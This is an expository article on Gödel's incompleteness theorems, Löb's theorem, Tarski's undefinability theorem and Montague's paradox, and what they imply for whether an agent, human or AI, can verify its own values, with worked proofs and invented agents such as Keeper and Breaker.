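# Gödel's, Tarski's and Löb's theorems and whether an agent can verify its own values

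## What the incompleteness theorems say, and what it would mean to verify one's values

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They apply to formal theories, which are sets of axioms with rules of inference exact enough that a computer can check every proof. The first theorem shows that any consistent formal theory containing enough arithmetic leaves some statement of arithmetic neither provable nor refutable. The second shows that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski's later theorem shows that arithmetical truth cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic, and Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 determines which statements about its own reliability a theory can prove.

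People have carried these theorems well beyond arithmetic, and one application concerns values. An agent, human or artificial, might try to establish with its own reasoning and by its own standards that its values are good. Call the attempt value self-verification. The usual argument that it must fail has three lines:

1. No system can prove its own soundness.
2. An agent is a system.
3. So no agent can confirm its own goodness.

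The forum essay *The Goedelian Architecture of Agency* gives the loosest version of the argument. It claims that an AI that runs on algorithmic axioms is "by definition" a formal system, so if it is consistent it must meet moral cases it cannot decide, and only an anchor from outside can supply what is missing. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives an academic version, arguing that any framework fit for reasoning about a general AI must contain arithmetic and so must fail to prove some true safety properties. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) includes a reasoning system in its definition of an agent and then applies the second incompleteness theorem to that system. Spivack, in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, reaches a similar conclusion from Alan Turing's halting problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014)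 were more careful in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They limited the worry to formal systems that reason about themselves, and concluded that we need to be careful in specifying how an agent reasons about its successors.

Whether the three lines form a valid argument depends on what "system", "prove" and "soundness" mean in the theorems, and on whether the theorems involve goodness at all.

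### Theories, proofs and truth

A formal theory has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms and a set of inference rules. There may be infinitely many axioms, but a computer must be able to decide whether any given sentence is one of them. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, is a small example. Its seven axioms govern zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication, and one of them is that zero is not the successor of any number. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It adds induction to Q: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. PA has a separate induction axiom for each formula, and so infinitely many axioms, but a computer can still recognise them.

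A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If A and "if A then B" are axioms, then those two lines followed by B form a proof of B. Truth, by contrast, depends on what the sentences are about. "1 + 1 = 3" is false of the natural numbers even if some set of axioms proves it.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it proves only true sentences. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation. A theory can be consistent and complete without being sound. An example is the theory in the language of arithmetic whose only axiom is "everything is equal to everything". It is consistent because the axiom is true in a world with exactly one object, and complete because every sentence in the language has a fixed truth value in such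 a world. But it is not sound as a theory of the numbers, since it proves 0 = 1. If the axioms of PA are true, as nearly all mathematicians think, then PA is sound but incomplete.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* cautions that "sound" and "complete" each have a second use. Logicians also call a proof calculus complete when it proves every logically valid sentence, and first-order logic is complete in that sense. PA uses first-order logic but still leaves some sentences about numbers undecided.

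### How a theory of numbers comes to describe proofs

PA has no symbols for sentences or proofs, so Gödel gave every expression a number, which turned facts about expressions into facts about numbers. In his scheme each symbol has a code (the symbol "0" has code 1 and "=" has code 5), and a string of symbols becomes a product of primes with those codes as exponents. The string "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430, and factoring 2430 recovers the string. A proof is a list of sentences, so it can be coded the same way, with the sentences' numbers as exponents.

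Statements about grammar then become statements about numbers. In this coding the variables have the numbers 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "n codes a variable" means "n is 2 to the power 12 + 2y for some y". The relation "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" is far more complicated, but a computer can check it, and a formula in the language of arithmetic can express any relation a computer can check. For each particular pair of numbers, even Q proves the formula if the relation holds and proves its negation if it doesn't.

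Putting "there is an x such that" in front of this formula gives the provability predicate, written □. □A is the arithmetical sentence expressing that A has a proof in the theory. If A has a proof, the theory can prove □A by using the number of that proof. But if A has no proof, the theory may not be able to prove ¬□A ("not □A"), because that would require ruling out infinitely many numbers.

For a theory T, a standard provability predicate meets three derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave an early form of them in 1939, and Löb gave the now usual list in 1955:

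- Condition 1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- Condition 2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Condition 3: T proves □A → □□A.

PA meets the first condition because, when A has a proof in PA, PA also proves that the proof's number encodes a proof of A. It meets the second because joining a proof of A to a proof of A → B and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and PA proves that this works. Proving the third requires formalizing the argument for the first inside PA, which takes about a dozen tedious pages.

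The last tool is the diagonal lemma, which produces self-reference without any word like "this". English has a version of it. Take the phrase "is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation" and do with it what it describes:

"is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation" is unprovable when preceded by its own quotation.

The result is a sentence that refers indirectly to itself.

In arithmetic, let diag(n) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the number n into the formula whose code is n. A computer can calculate diag, so the language can express it. Take any property A that the language can express. Let F(x) be the formula "diag(x) has property A", let n be the code of F, and let D be the sentence F(n). D is equivalent to "diag(n) has property A", and diag(n) is the code of D. So for every such property, there is a sentence D that the theory proves equivalent to the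 statement that D has the property. The lemma establishes only this equivalence. The common description of D as a sentence about itself is easily misleading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, because two sentences can have the same truth value without meaning the same thing.

### The two theorems

Apply the lemma to unprovability. The result is a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G.

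Suppose T proves G. Then T also proves □G, by condition 1, and ¬□G, by the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G.

Now suppose T proves ¬G. Then it also proves □G, which means "some number codes a proof of G". But if T is consistent, no such proof exists, and T can prove of each number 0, 1, 2, and so on that it does not code one. T would therefore prove that such a number exists while also ruling out each particular number. This is a serious defect but not a contradiction, so Gödel had to assume something slightly stronger than consistency to exclude it. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a modified predicate, roughly "has a proof, and no smaller number codes a proof of the negation".

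The first theorem, in its modern form, is that every consistent theory with computable axioms that contains Q leaves some sentence of its language undecided. If T is consistent, G is true, because G is equivalent to the statement that T does not prove G, and T does not prove it. This unprovability is relative to T. Adding G to T as an axiom gives a theory that proves G in one line, although the enlarged theory has an undecided sentence of its own.

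For the second theorem, let ⊥ be an absurdity such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T then becomes the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥, or Con(T) for short. The proof consists in carrying out the first half of the argument above inside T:

1. T proves G → (□G → ⊥), which restates half of the equivalence for G.
2. T proves □G → (□□G → □⊥), by condition 1 and two uses of condition 2.
3. T proves □G → □□G, by condition 3.
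4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves □G → □⊥: if G has a proof, so does an absurdity.
5. Turned round, this is ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, and with the equivalence it gives Con(T) → G.

If T proved Con(T), it would prove G, and a consistent T does not. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

The standard proofs of the second theorem need somewhat more arithmetic than Q, about as much as primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory between Q and PA in strength. They also need a provability predicate of the standard kind. Each hypothesis excludes real cases:

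| Hypothesis | First theorem | Second theorem | A case without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable axioms | Needed | Needed | The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is sound and complete, but no program can list it |
| Enough arithmetic | Q, or the means to interpret Q | About PRA | Arithmetic with addition and no multiplication is complete |
| Consistency | Needed | Needed | An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including Con(T) |
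| Standard provability predicate | Not needed | Needed | T proves the "consistency" sentence built from Rosser's predicate |

The first line of the argument about agents is true for theories that meet these hypotheses. Soundness is stronger than consistency, and it cannot be stated as a single sentence in the language of T, which has no truth predicate. The nearest substitute is the reflection principle, the collection of all sentences of the form □A → A (if T proves A, then A). One of these sentences, □⊥ → ⊥, is Con(T), so T cannot prove them all.

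Less follows from the second theorem than people tend to suppose. An inconsistent theory T proves everything, including Con(T), so *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* concludes that even a consistent theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to believe it consistent. The theorem therefore denies a consistent agent a proof that an inconsistent agent could also give.

The second theorem concerns only what can be derived in T, so it leaves open whether we can know by other means that T is consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a principle that PA does not prove, induction along a certain infinite ordering. A sceptic about PA may also doubt Gentzen's principle, but the premises of any argument can be doubted. The second theorem mainly damaged Hilbert's programme, the hope of securing powerful theories by proofs in weak and uncontroversial ones. If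 set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove it either.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that a person contradicts himself if he claims to see with certainty both that the axioms of some theory T are correct and that they contain all of mathematics. Seeing that the axioms are correct includes seeing that they are consistent, which does not follow from the axioms themselves. The person can still trust the axioms, add the statement that they are consistent, Con(T), to get a stronger theory that is sound if T is, and then repeat the step. But he cannot hold that the original axioms already contained everything he accepts.

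### What falls outside

The incompleteness theorems do not apply to some substantial theories. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the natural numbers with addition alone is complete, and that a mechanical procedure decides every sentence in it. Thoralf Skolem found the same for multiplication alone. Tarski proved that elementary Euclidean geometry and the elementary theory of the real numbers are also complete and decidable, even though the latter has both addition and multiplication. Gödel's argument does not carry over to the reals because it codes proofs as whole numbers, and the first-order language of the reals cannot define which reals are whole numbers.

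The incompleteness theorems may also not apply to a short list of rules. A code of conduct might answer only three yes-or-no questions (may I lie, must I repay debts, may I open other people's letters) and have no other vocabulary. With one axiom for each question, the code is complete, and an eight-row truth table is enough to check that the answers do not conflict. The theorems do not apply to this code because it cannot express arithmetic. Being short would not be enough, since Q has only seven axioms and is incomplete, as is every consistent extension of it with computable axioms.

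None of this is self-verification in the strict sense, because neither Presburger's theory nor the code of conduct has the vocabulary to express its own consistency. The person who fills in the truth table is reasoning outside the code, but may also be the person who lives by it. An agent's values may cover only part of what it can reason about, and where they form a simple list, the incompleteness theorems don't prevent the agent from checking them for conflicts.

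### Is an agent a system?

The second line of the argument depends on a loose use of the word "system". Every computer program follows exact rules, but most programs are not formal theories. A chess engine, for example, asserts no sentences, so it can be neither consistent nor inconsistent. The research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* likewise points out that a large language model is not a first-order theory, that its "consistency" has no exact definition, and that Gödel's theorems do not directly apply to it. In a formal theory with classical logic, one contradiction makes every sentence provable, but a chatbot or a person can affirm something one day and deny it the next without going on to affirm everything.

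It is also easy to slide from the agent to the theory in which somebody describes the agent. Gumbau Mezquita requires that the framework for reasoning about a general AI contain PA. That premise, if granted, makes the framework incomplete, and so limits whoever is using the framework to verify the AI. It does not turn the AI into a theory. (The paper also has it that first-order logic is too weak to contain PA, because first-order axioms cannot exclude unintended models. PA is a first-order theory, and it has such models.)

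The second line would be true of some agents, such as a program that acts only on what it can prove from fixed axioms. Researchers have studied such designs in detail. But even if an agent's beliefs are exactly the theorems of some T that meets every hypothesis, it remains to be shown that the third line follows.

### Three questions an agent can ask about itself

Such an agent might ask whether its beliefs are consistent. It might ask whether its inferences preserve truth, meaning they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Or it might ask whether its values, which are among its premises, are good.

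Two invented agents, Keeper and Breaker, help show which of these questions the theorems bear on. Every act open to them has a number, from which a program can tell whether the act keeps a promise, breaks one or does neither. Both agents believe PA, and each has one further axiom. Keeper's defines an act as good exactly when it keeps a promise, and Breaker's defines an act as good exactly when it breaks one.

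Each agent is consistent if and only if PA is, because "good" is a new word with an explicit definition, and adding a definition cannot create a contradiction. By the second theorem, neither agent can prove its own consistency. Nor can either agent prove, of any sentence, that it will never prove that sentence. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that even one sentence is unprovable would show consistency. Keeper therefore cannot prove that it will never derive "this act of betrayal is good", for the same reason that it cannot prove that it will never derive 0 = 1. With Con(T) as an extra premise, Keeper can prove that T never derives the sentence about betrayal, because T already proves that the betrayal is not good, and a consistent theory cannot prove both.

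Keeper and Breaker also use the same rules of first-order logic, and logicians have an ordinary mathematical proof that those rules lead from truths only to truths. Soundness therefore needs true axioms as well as good rules. The theorems bear on this question through the reflection principle, which neither agent can prove in full. The forum post *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* explains that a reasoner cannot derive the soundness of its logic within that logic, yet has to believe in that soundness before it can act with confidence on anything it derives. Keeper and Breaker must both presuppose soundness to use their logic at all.

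The two agents have opposite values, but this difference does not affect how either theorem applies to them. The hypotheses concern computable axioms, arithmetic, consistency and the form of a predicate, and the conclusions concern undecided sentences and Con(T). Replacing one agent's value axiom with the other's changes none of these. The second theorem is about consistency, and it extends to soundness because soundness includes consistency, but neither theorem is about whether values are good. An oracle that certified both agents' consistency and logic would therefore not help anyone choose between them.

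The first theorem has equally little bearing on ethics. *The Goedelian Architecture of Agency* predicted that a consistent AI must run into undecidable moral cases. Keeper is consistent (if PA is) and incomplete, yet for every individual act it proves either that the act is good or that it is not, because a program can check the definition and PA settles every such check. Gödel's construction yields an undecided sentence about numbers. Some sweeping moral generalisations might also be undecidable for Keeper, since one can build a hard arithmetical problem into the description of a class of acts, but the theorem gives no reason to expect trouble in the dilemmas that worry people. Even if incompleteness were the problem, the essay's remedy, an external axiom of unconditional human worth, would not fix it, because the extended theory would still have computable axioms and enough arithmetic for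 the theorem to apply.

Keeper can easily confirm its own goodness. Asked whether keeping promises is good, it answers yes, and its one-line proof is its value axiom. Breaker can prove just as easily that breaking them is good. When an agent is judged by its own standard, approval is too easy to obtain, much as an inconsistent theory can easily prove itself consistent. This is a serious problem for value self-verification, but it is an old problem about circular justification and does not depend on Gödel's theorems.

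Some limits on an agent's ability to check its own rules are unrelated to incompleteness. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2026) considered an AI system trying to verify that it has correctly interpreted the rules meant to govern it. He proved that this task, as he modelled it, is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This is a lower bound on the computation required, so an agent with enough time, or with easy enough rules, might still finish the check. The result does not address whether the rules are good.

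A defender of the original argument could reasonably reply that moral sentences may be true or false like any others, and that having good values could then mean having true value axioms. Goodness would be part of soundness, and no agent of this kind can prove its own soundness. It is true that the agent cannot prove the whole reflection principle. But Keeper and Breaker fail to prove it because of their shared arithmetic, at the instance □⊥ → ⊥, and they would fail there even if all their value axioms were true. Each agent can prove the instance for its own value axiom V, because it proves V outright and therefore also proves □V → V, whether or not V is true. The harder cases lie between the whole principle and these single axioms. An agent may want to rely on moral conclusions it has not reached yet, and to believe in advance that if it ever proves an act right, the act is right. Löb's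 theorem determines exactly when it can prove that.

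## An agent that treats its own moral conclusions as reliable

Let T be a theory with computable axioms, enough arithmetic and a standard provability predicate, and let □A formalize "T proves A". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The converse also holds, because a theory that proves A proves every conditional that ends in A. So T proves "if T proves A, then A" for exactly those sentences A that it already proves.

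The theorem answered a question that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H, whereas Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. At first sight, H could be either provable and true or unprovable and false. In *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, Löb (1955) showed that T proves H. He first applied his method only to H, and the journal's referee suggested the general form. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, trace the modern logic of provability back to Henkin's question and the first replies to it.

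### The proof

The proof resembles a paradox that also appears in Löb's paper. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then cruelty is good." Suppose B is true. Then, as B states, if B is true, cruelty is good. Since we supposed B is true, cruelty is good. We have shown that if B is true, cruelty is good. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore cruelty is good.

The same reasoning would prove any conclusion. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls it Curry's paradox and uses it to prove that Santa Claus exists. T has no truth predicate, so Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The argument then needs only one step from provability to truth, and the assumption that T proves □A → A supplies it.

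The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → A). Then:

1. T proves S → (□S → A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. T proves □(S → (□S → A)), by condition 1.
3. T proves □S → □(□S → A), by condition 2.
4. T proves □S → (□□S → □A), by condition 2 again.
5. T proves □S → □□S, by condition 3.
6. T proves □S → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T proves □A → A, by assumption.
8. T proves □S → A, from lines 6 and 7.
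9. T proves S, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. T proves □S, by condition 1.
11. T proves A, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every sentence A, and the assumption enters only at line 7.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Con(T) is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if T proves Con(T), it also proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

Conversely, Gödel's second theorem implies Löb's. Suppose T proves □A → A but does not prove A. Then T + ¬A is consistent and proves ¬□A, which says that T does not prove A. T + ¬A also proves that if T does not prove A, then T + ¬A is consistent. So T + ¬A proves its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out.

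### Trusting a verdict in advance

Suppose an agent's beliefs are the theorems of T, and its language includes "act a is good". Unlike Keeper and Breaker in the previous section, whose definitions settled whether each act was good, this agent has only a few value axioms. They approve of things like helping an injured stranger, but none of them mentions tormenting a captive for amusement, which we will call act c.

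Suppose that this agent believes of every act, in advance, that if it proves the act good, then the act is good. In the notation above, T proves □Good(a) → Good(a) for every a. By Löb's theorem T then proves Good(a) for every a, including c. Spelled out for c, with S equivalent to "if I prove S, then c is good", the agent reasons as follows:

*Suppose I prove S. Then I will also prove that I have proved S. I will prove what S states as well, so I will prove that c is good. Whatever I prove good is good. So if I prove S, then c is good. But that is S, so I have now proved S, and c is good.*

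This reasoning doesn't depend on what c is, what "good" means, or what the agent actually values. An agent that trusted its verdicts of "illegal" in the same way would prove every act illegal.

If no value axiom condemns anything, the agent remains consistent but approves of everything. Keeper would contradict itself, because its axioms already prove that an act of betrayal is not good, and it would also prove that the act is good. An agent that also trusts its verdicts of "not good" contradicts itself whatever its value axioms are. It believes that if it proves c is not good, then c is not good. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves that c is not good, having already proved that c is good. The contradiction arises even if the agent trusts both verdicts on only one act.

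An agent can make the conditional "if the agent proves c good, then c is good" false by believing it. Before the agent adopts this belief, it does not prove c good, so the conditional is true of it because the "if" part is false. Once the agent adopts the belief, it comes to prove c good. If c is not good, the conditional is then false of the agent.

The agent can still accept each verdict when it finds the proof. If it proves that helping the stranger is good, it can act on that conclusion. Its program may contain the rule "do a if you have found a proof that a is good", and the agent can follow this rule without believing that its proofs are reliable in general. For each act a that it has proved good, it can also prove the conditional "if there is a proof that a is good, then a is good".

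The agent loses the ability to rely on a proof that it does not have. Suppose its log records that yesterday it proved some act d good, but it has deleted the proof. The log is evidence for □Good(d). To infer Good(d) from this, the agent needs the conditional □Good(d) → Good(d), which it can prove only if it can prove Good(d). If the log is accurate, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of Good(d), though perhaps long after the agent had to decide. The loss is more serious for an agent that must approve a successor before the successor has reached any conclusions.

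A limited form of advance trust is available. For any fixed length, say a million symbols, T proves "if some proof of at most a million symbols shows that d is good, then d is good". This works because there are only finitely many candidate proofs. If one of them proves that d is good, then T proves that d is good. If none does, checking each one gives a proof in T of that fact. Checking every candidate up to a million symbols is infeasible, but the example shows that Löb's theorem concerns trust in proofs of unlimited length.

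### Which agents the argument applies to

In *Forever Undecided* (1987), a book of logic puzzles, Smullyan replaces theories with people who reason, and reads □p as "I believe p, or will at some point". He illustrates Löb's theorem with a story about a man with rheumatism, whose doctor tells him that a cure is largely psychological: if he believes it will work, it will. The man travels to the island where the cure, a course of baths, is offered. Every native there is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. One native tells the man that if he ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work.

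The man reasons that if he comes to believe the native is a knight, he will believe what the native said. He will also notice that he believes the native is a knight, so he will believe that the cure works, and by the doctor's assurance it will. So if he believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. This is what the native told him, so the native is a knight. The man now believes that, so he concludes that the cure will work. The native's remark has the role of S in the proof, and the doctor's assurance has the role of □A → A. The cure does work if the doctor was right. An agent that trusts its own verdict on c in advance gives itself the same assurance about c, but without a doctor's knowledge to support it.

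Smullyan calls a reasoner "conceited" if he believes he cannot believe anything false. A "modest" reasoner believes "if I believe p, then p is true" only when he already believes p. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that a reasoner who meets certain conditions must be modest.

| Condition | Smullyan's name for it | Lines of the proof that use it | How an agent can fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes all tautologies and draws every logical consequence of its beliefs | Type 1 | All | It has limited time and memory |
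| It believes that it draws these consequences | Added in type 2 | 3 and 4 | It knows that it overlooks things |
| When it believes p, it believes that it believes p | Normal; added in type 3 | 2 and 10 | It has beliefs it has never noticed |
| It believes that it always notices its beliefs in this way | Added in type 4 | 5 | It doubts its powers of introspection |
| For every q, there is some p that it believes equivalent to "if I believe p, then q" | Reflexive | 1 and 9 | It has no such sentence, or rejects the equivalence |
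| It recognises the reasoner it trusts as itself | Built into the word "I" | 7 to 10 | It knows itself only under another description |

No human meets the first condition. There are infinitely many tautologies, and Smullyan concedes that believing them all requires something like immortality. People also know that they miss consequences of their beliefs, so they fail the second condition too. A chatbot that affirms a principle and then denies an obvious consequence of it also fails the first condition. Agents that hold beliefs with some degree of probability need separate treatment.

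A person can avoid meeting the condition about self-reference. A visitor to the island can decline to believe that every native is a knight or a knave, and Smullyan recommends this to visitors who hear a dangerous remark. Someone who reads the sentence "if I believe this sentence, then cruelty is good" can likewise decide that it makes no definite claim. But a theory with enough arithmetic always meets the condition, because the equivalence can be proved in it using the diagonal lemma.

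Recognising oneself matters because the proof moves from "I have proved S" to "the reasoner I trust has proved S". Suppose an agent believes, on good evidence, that the program on server 12 proves acts good only when they are good, but does not know that it is that program. After deriving S, it has no grounds for the step at line 10, so it does not approve c. If it learns which program it is and keeps the trust, it can complete the argument. Rosser's modified provability predicate provides a similar case in formal logic. If T is consistent, the predicate applies to exactly the sentences that T proves, but T cannot prove that it does.

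Unlimited self-trust is still unsafe for an agent that fails some of the conditions, though the consequences may be milder. Take a conceited reasoner of type 1 who accepts some sentence of the form "p is true if and only if I will never believe p". He concludes that he will never believe p, and therefore that p is true. He now believes p while also believing that he doesn't, so he is wrong about himself but has not contradicted himself. A reasoner of type 4 who accepts such a sentence becomes inconsistent merely by believing that he is consistent.

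Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies the theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use as models of rational agents. He lists four conditions for deriving it: a self-referential sentence like S, and three principles that correspond to the three derivability conditions. The usual logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, satisfy these three principles and have an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If self-reference is added, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence. The usual logic of belief, KD45, has only the weaker axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. Because this axiom states that the agent's beliefs are consistent, adding self-reference implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

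Ahrenbach concludes that these logics cannot describe human-like agents, since humans can reason about self-referential sentences, and he proposes two logics with weaker axioms. His derivations are right, but it is less clear that his conclusion follows, because someone can understand a self-referential sentence without accepting the equivalence that the proof needs. He also argues that the standard models already contain self-reference in common knowledge, since a fact is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. But S5 stays consistent when one adds that kind of self-reference. The problem comes from sentences like S, in which the agent's belief in the sentence is the "if" part of a conditional.

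One could reply that the conditions are ideals of rationality, and that an artificial agent might come much closer to them than any person. That seems a fair reason not to build unrestricted self-trust into a proof-based agent. Such an agent could also recognize the danger itself. Smullyan shows that a reasoner of type 4 is modest if and only if he believes that he is modest. For theories, this means that T proves □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem stated inside T. The agent can therefore predict that if it comes to trust its approval of c in advance, it will approve c.

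### Adding the trust as an axiom

If T cannot prove that its verdicts are reliable, the agent might assume that they are. Let T⁺ be T plus two axioms for every act a: if T proves that a is good, then a is good, and if T proves that a is not good, then a is not good. If T is sound, these axioms are true, so T⁺ is sound too.

T⁺ avoids the earlier contradiction because its new axioms are about T. To see where Löb's argument fails, let S be equivalent to "if T proves S, then c is good". The first nine lines still hold, and T⁺ proves S. Line 10 requires a proof in T⁺ that *T* proves S, but the proof of S is not a proof in T, because it uses an axiom that T lacks.

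The agent's beliefs are now the theorems of T⁺, and some of its verdicts may depend on the new axioms. It trusts only the verdicts it could have reached before adopting those axioms. To trust all its present verdicts, it would need to prove "if T⁺ proves that a is good, then a is good", but Löb's theorem applies to T⁺ just as it did to T. The agent can add this statement as an axiom too, but then it has a third theory, with verdicts that the latest axiom does not cover.

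Taking infinitely many steps does not close the gap. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the same process for statements of consistency. Combining T, T⁺, T⁺⁺ and so on gives a single theory whose axioms a computer can still recognise, so this theory cannot prove its own consistency either. One can then extend it and continue, as long as the language can describe the extended theory.

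A designer may want to skip the sequence and write down one theory U whose axioms include "if U proves that a is good, then a is good", with the matching axiom for "not good". Such a theory can be written down because the diagonal lemma allows an axiom to refer to the theory that contains it. But U proves these conditionals, since they are its axioms, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that every act is both good and not good. Trusting a fixed set of axioms is therefore very different from trusting a set that includes the axioms expressing that trust.

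Breaker can make the safe kind of extension as easily as Keeper can, by adding the axiom that whatever its old theory proves good is good. If PA is sound, the extended theory is consistent, and Breaker still approves of every broken promise. The added trust covers the inferences from Breaker's axioms to its verdicts, but the problem is in the axioms themselves.

### A machine that can check everything

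Suppose a machine's memory holds a table of 1,000 acts, each marked as good or not good. The table marks act 417, tormenting a captive for amusement, as good. The machine has no other beliefs and no general arithmetic, so the incompleteness theorems don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to the three-rule code of conduct in the previous section.

The machine also has a routine that checks that each act in the table has exactly one mark. After 1,000 look-ups, the routine reports no conflicts. This proves that the machine contains no contradiction, because the table is the only place one could come from.

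The machine can even have the advance trust that Löb's theorem rules out for Keeper. If it approves an act exactly when the table marks that act as good, and it can form sentences such as "if I approve act 417, then act 417 is good", it can confirm all 1,000 of these sentences from the table. This doesn't lead to collapse, because the machine can approve acts but not sentences. It cannot form a sentence equivalent to "if I approve this sentence, then act 417 is good", so it is not reflexive in Smullyan's sense.

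So the machine can establish that it is consistent and that all its future verdicts will agree with what it counts as good, yet it still approves of torment. Its checks miss this error because they only compare the table with itself. An agent can therefore fail to verify its values even when Löb's limit does not apply to it.

To see whether the limit is sufficient, suppose we correct the entry for act 417 and there is now a good case for every entry in the table, on whatever account of a good moral case we choose. We then give the machine PA and a provability predicate for its enlarged theory, without changing the table. Löb's theorem now applies, so the machine can no longer prove its own consistency, and for an act that the table marks as not good, it cannot prove "if I prove this act good, then it is good". But the case for each entry is as strong as before, because it never depended on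 the machine being unable to do arithmetic. If the values were adequately verified before the change, they still are.

The machine now has a new way to go wrong, because if PA were inconsistent, it could prove that torment is good, whatever its table contained. But this is a doubt about arithmetic, and it would apply equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge. It gives no reason to think that any entry in the table is mistaken.

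The critic might instead insist that an agent verifies its values only if it proves, from its own axioms, that every verdict it will ever reach is right. Löb's theorem rules this out for a consistent agent of the kind it covers, unless the agent proves every act good. But the original machine, which approved of tormenting captives, met this stricter requirement after 1,000 look-ups. Meeting it shows only that an agent's verdicts agree with its own standard of goodness.

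## A standard of correctness applied to itself

An agent whose verdicts all agree with its standard may still ask whether the standard is correct. To ask this in its own language, it needs a word such as "correct" that applies to its own sentences, including those that contain the word. A formula of arithmetic can define proof, the subject of Löb's theorem, but no such formula can define truth, the subject of Tarski's theorem.

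### Tarski's theorem

Let ⌜A⌝ be the code number of the sentence A. If a formula True(x) defined arithmetical truth, it would hold of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic, so every sentence of the form True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A would be true. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4. These equivalences make up the T-schema.

Suppose that such a formula exists. Then:

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which arithmetic proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).
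2. The T-schema includes True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.
3. Together these give True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), a contradiction.

So no formula in the language of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. L is a formal version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true."

An agent can't avoid this problem by adding "true" as a new, undefined word with the T-schema as its axioms. The diagonal lemma also applies to formulas that contain the new word, so the same three steps would make the agent's theory inconsistent.

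Gödel's theorems need axioms that a computer can recognise, but Tarski's theorem holds even for the theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem also gives a quick proof of incompleteness. A formula of arithmetic can define "PA proves x" but not "x is true", so provability in PA and truth must differ. If PA is sound, everything it proves is true, so some true sentence must have no proof in PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), Gödel seems to have proved Tarski's theorem before Tarski did.

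### "I correctly judge that"

The T-schema includes A → True(⌜A⌝), so an agent whose judgments satisfied it would have a correct judgment on every question. Someone who says "I correctly judge that lying is wrong" claims much less, and may have no view on other questions.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that a notion of this weaker kind, knowledge, also leads to paradox. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) traces their result to a special case of the surprise examination, a puzzle about a teacher who announces a test on a day the pupils cannot predict. Montague gave a general theorem in 1963. Write C(⌜A⌝) for "I correctly judge that A". No consistent theory with enough arithmetic contains all four of these principles:

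- **Accuracy:** C(⌜A⌝) → A.
- **Judged accuracy:** the agent correctly judges every instance of Accuracy.
- **Arithmetic:** C(⌜A⌝), whenever arithmetic proves A.
- **Inference:** C(⌜A → B⌝) → (C(⌜A⌝) → C(⌜B⌝)).

For the proof, let N be a sentence equivalent to "I do not correctly judge that N". The agent can reason:

*Suppose I correctly judge that N. Then N is true, by Accuracy, so I do not correctly judge that N. This contradicts what I supposed, so I do not correctly judge that N. But that is N, so N is true. I used only arithmetic and one instance of Accuracy, and I correctly judge both. By Inference, I correctly judge what follows from them, so I correctly judge that N.*

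The agent has now shown both that it correctly judges N and that it doesn't.

Any predicate that satisfies the T-schema also satisfies these four principles, so Montague's theorem covers every case that Tarski's covers and more. Unlike Löb's theorem, it doesn't require C to stand for proof, so C could stand for the verdicts of an ideal judge that no program can imitate. Montague's argument also doesn't assume that the agent notices its own judgments, as Löb's does at the step from □S to □□S.

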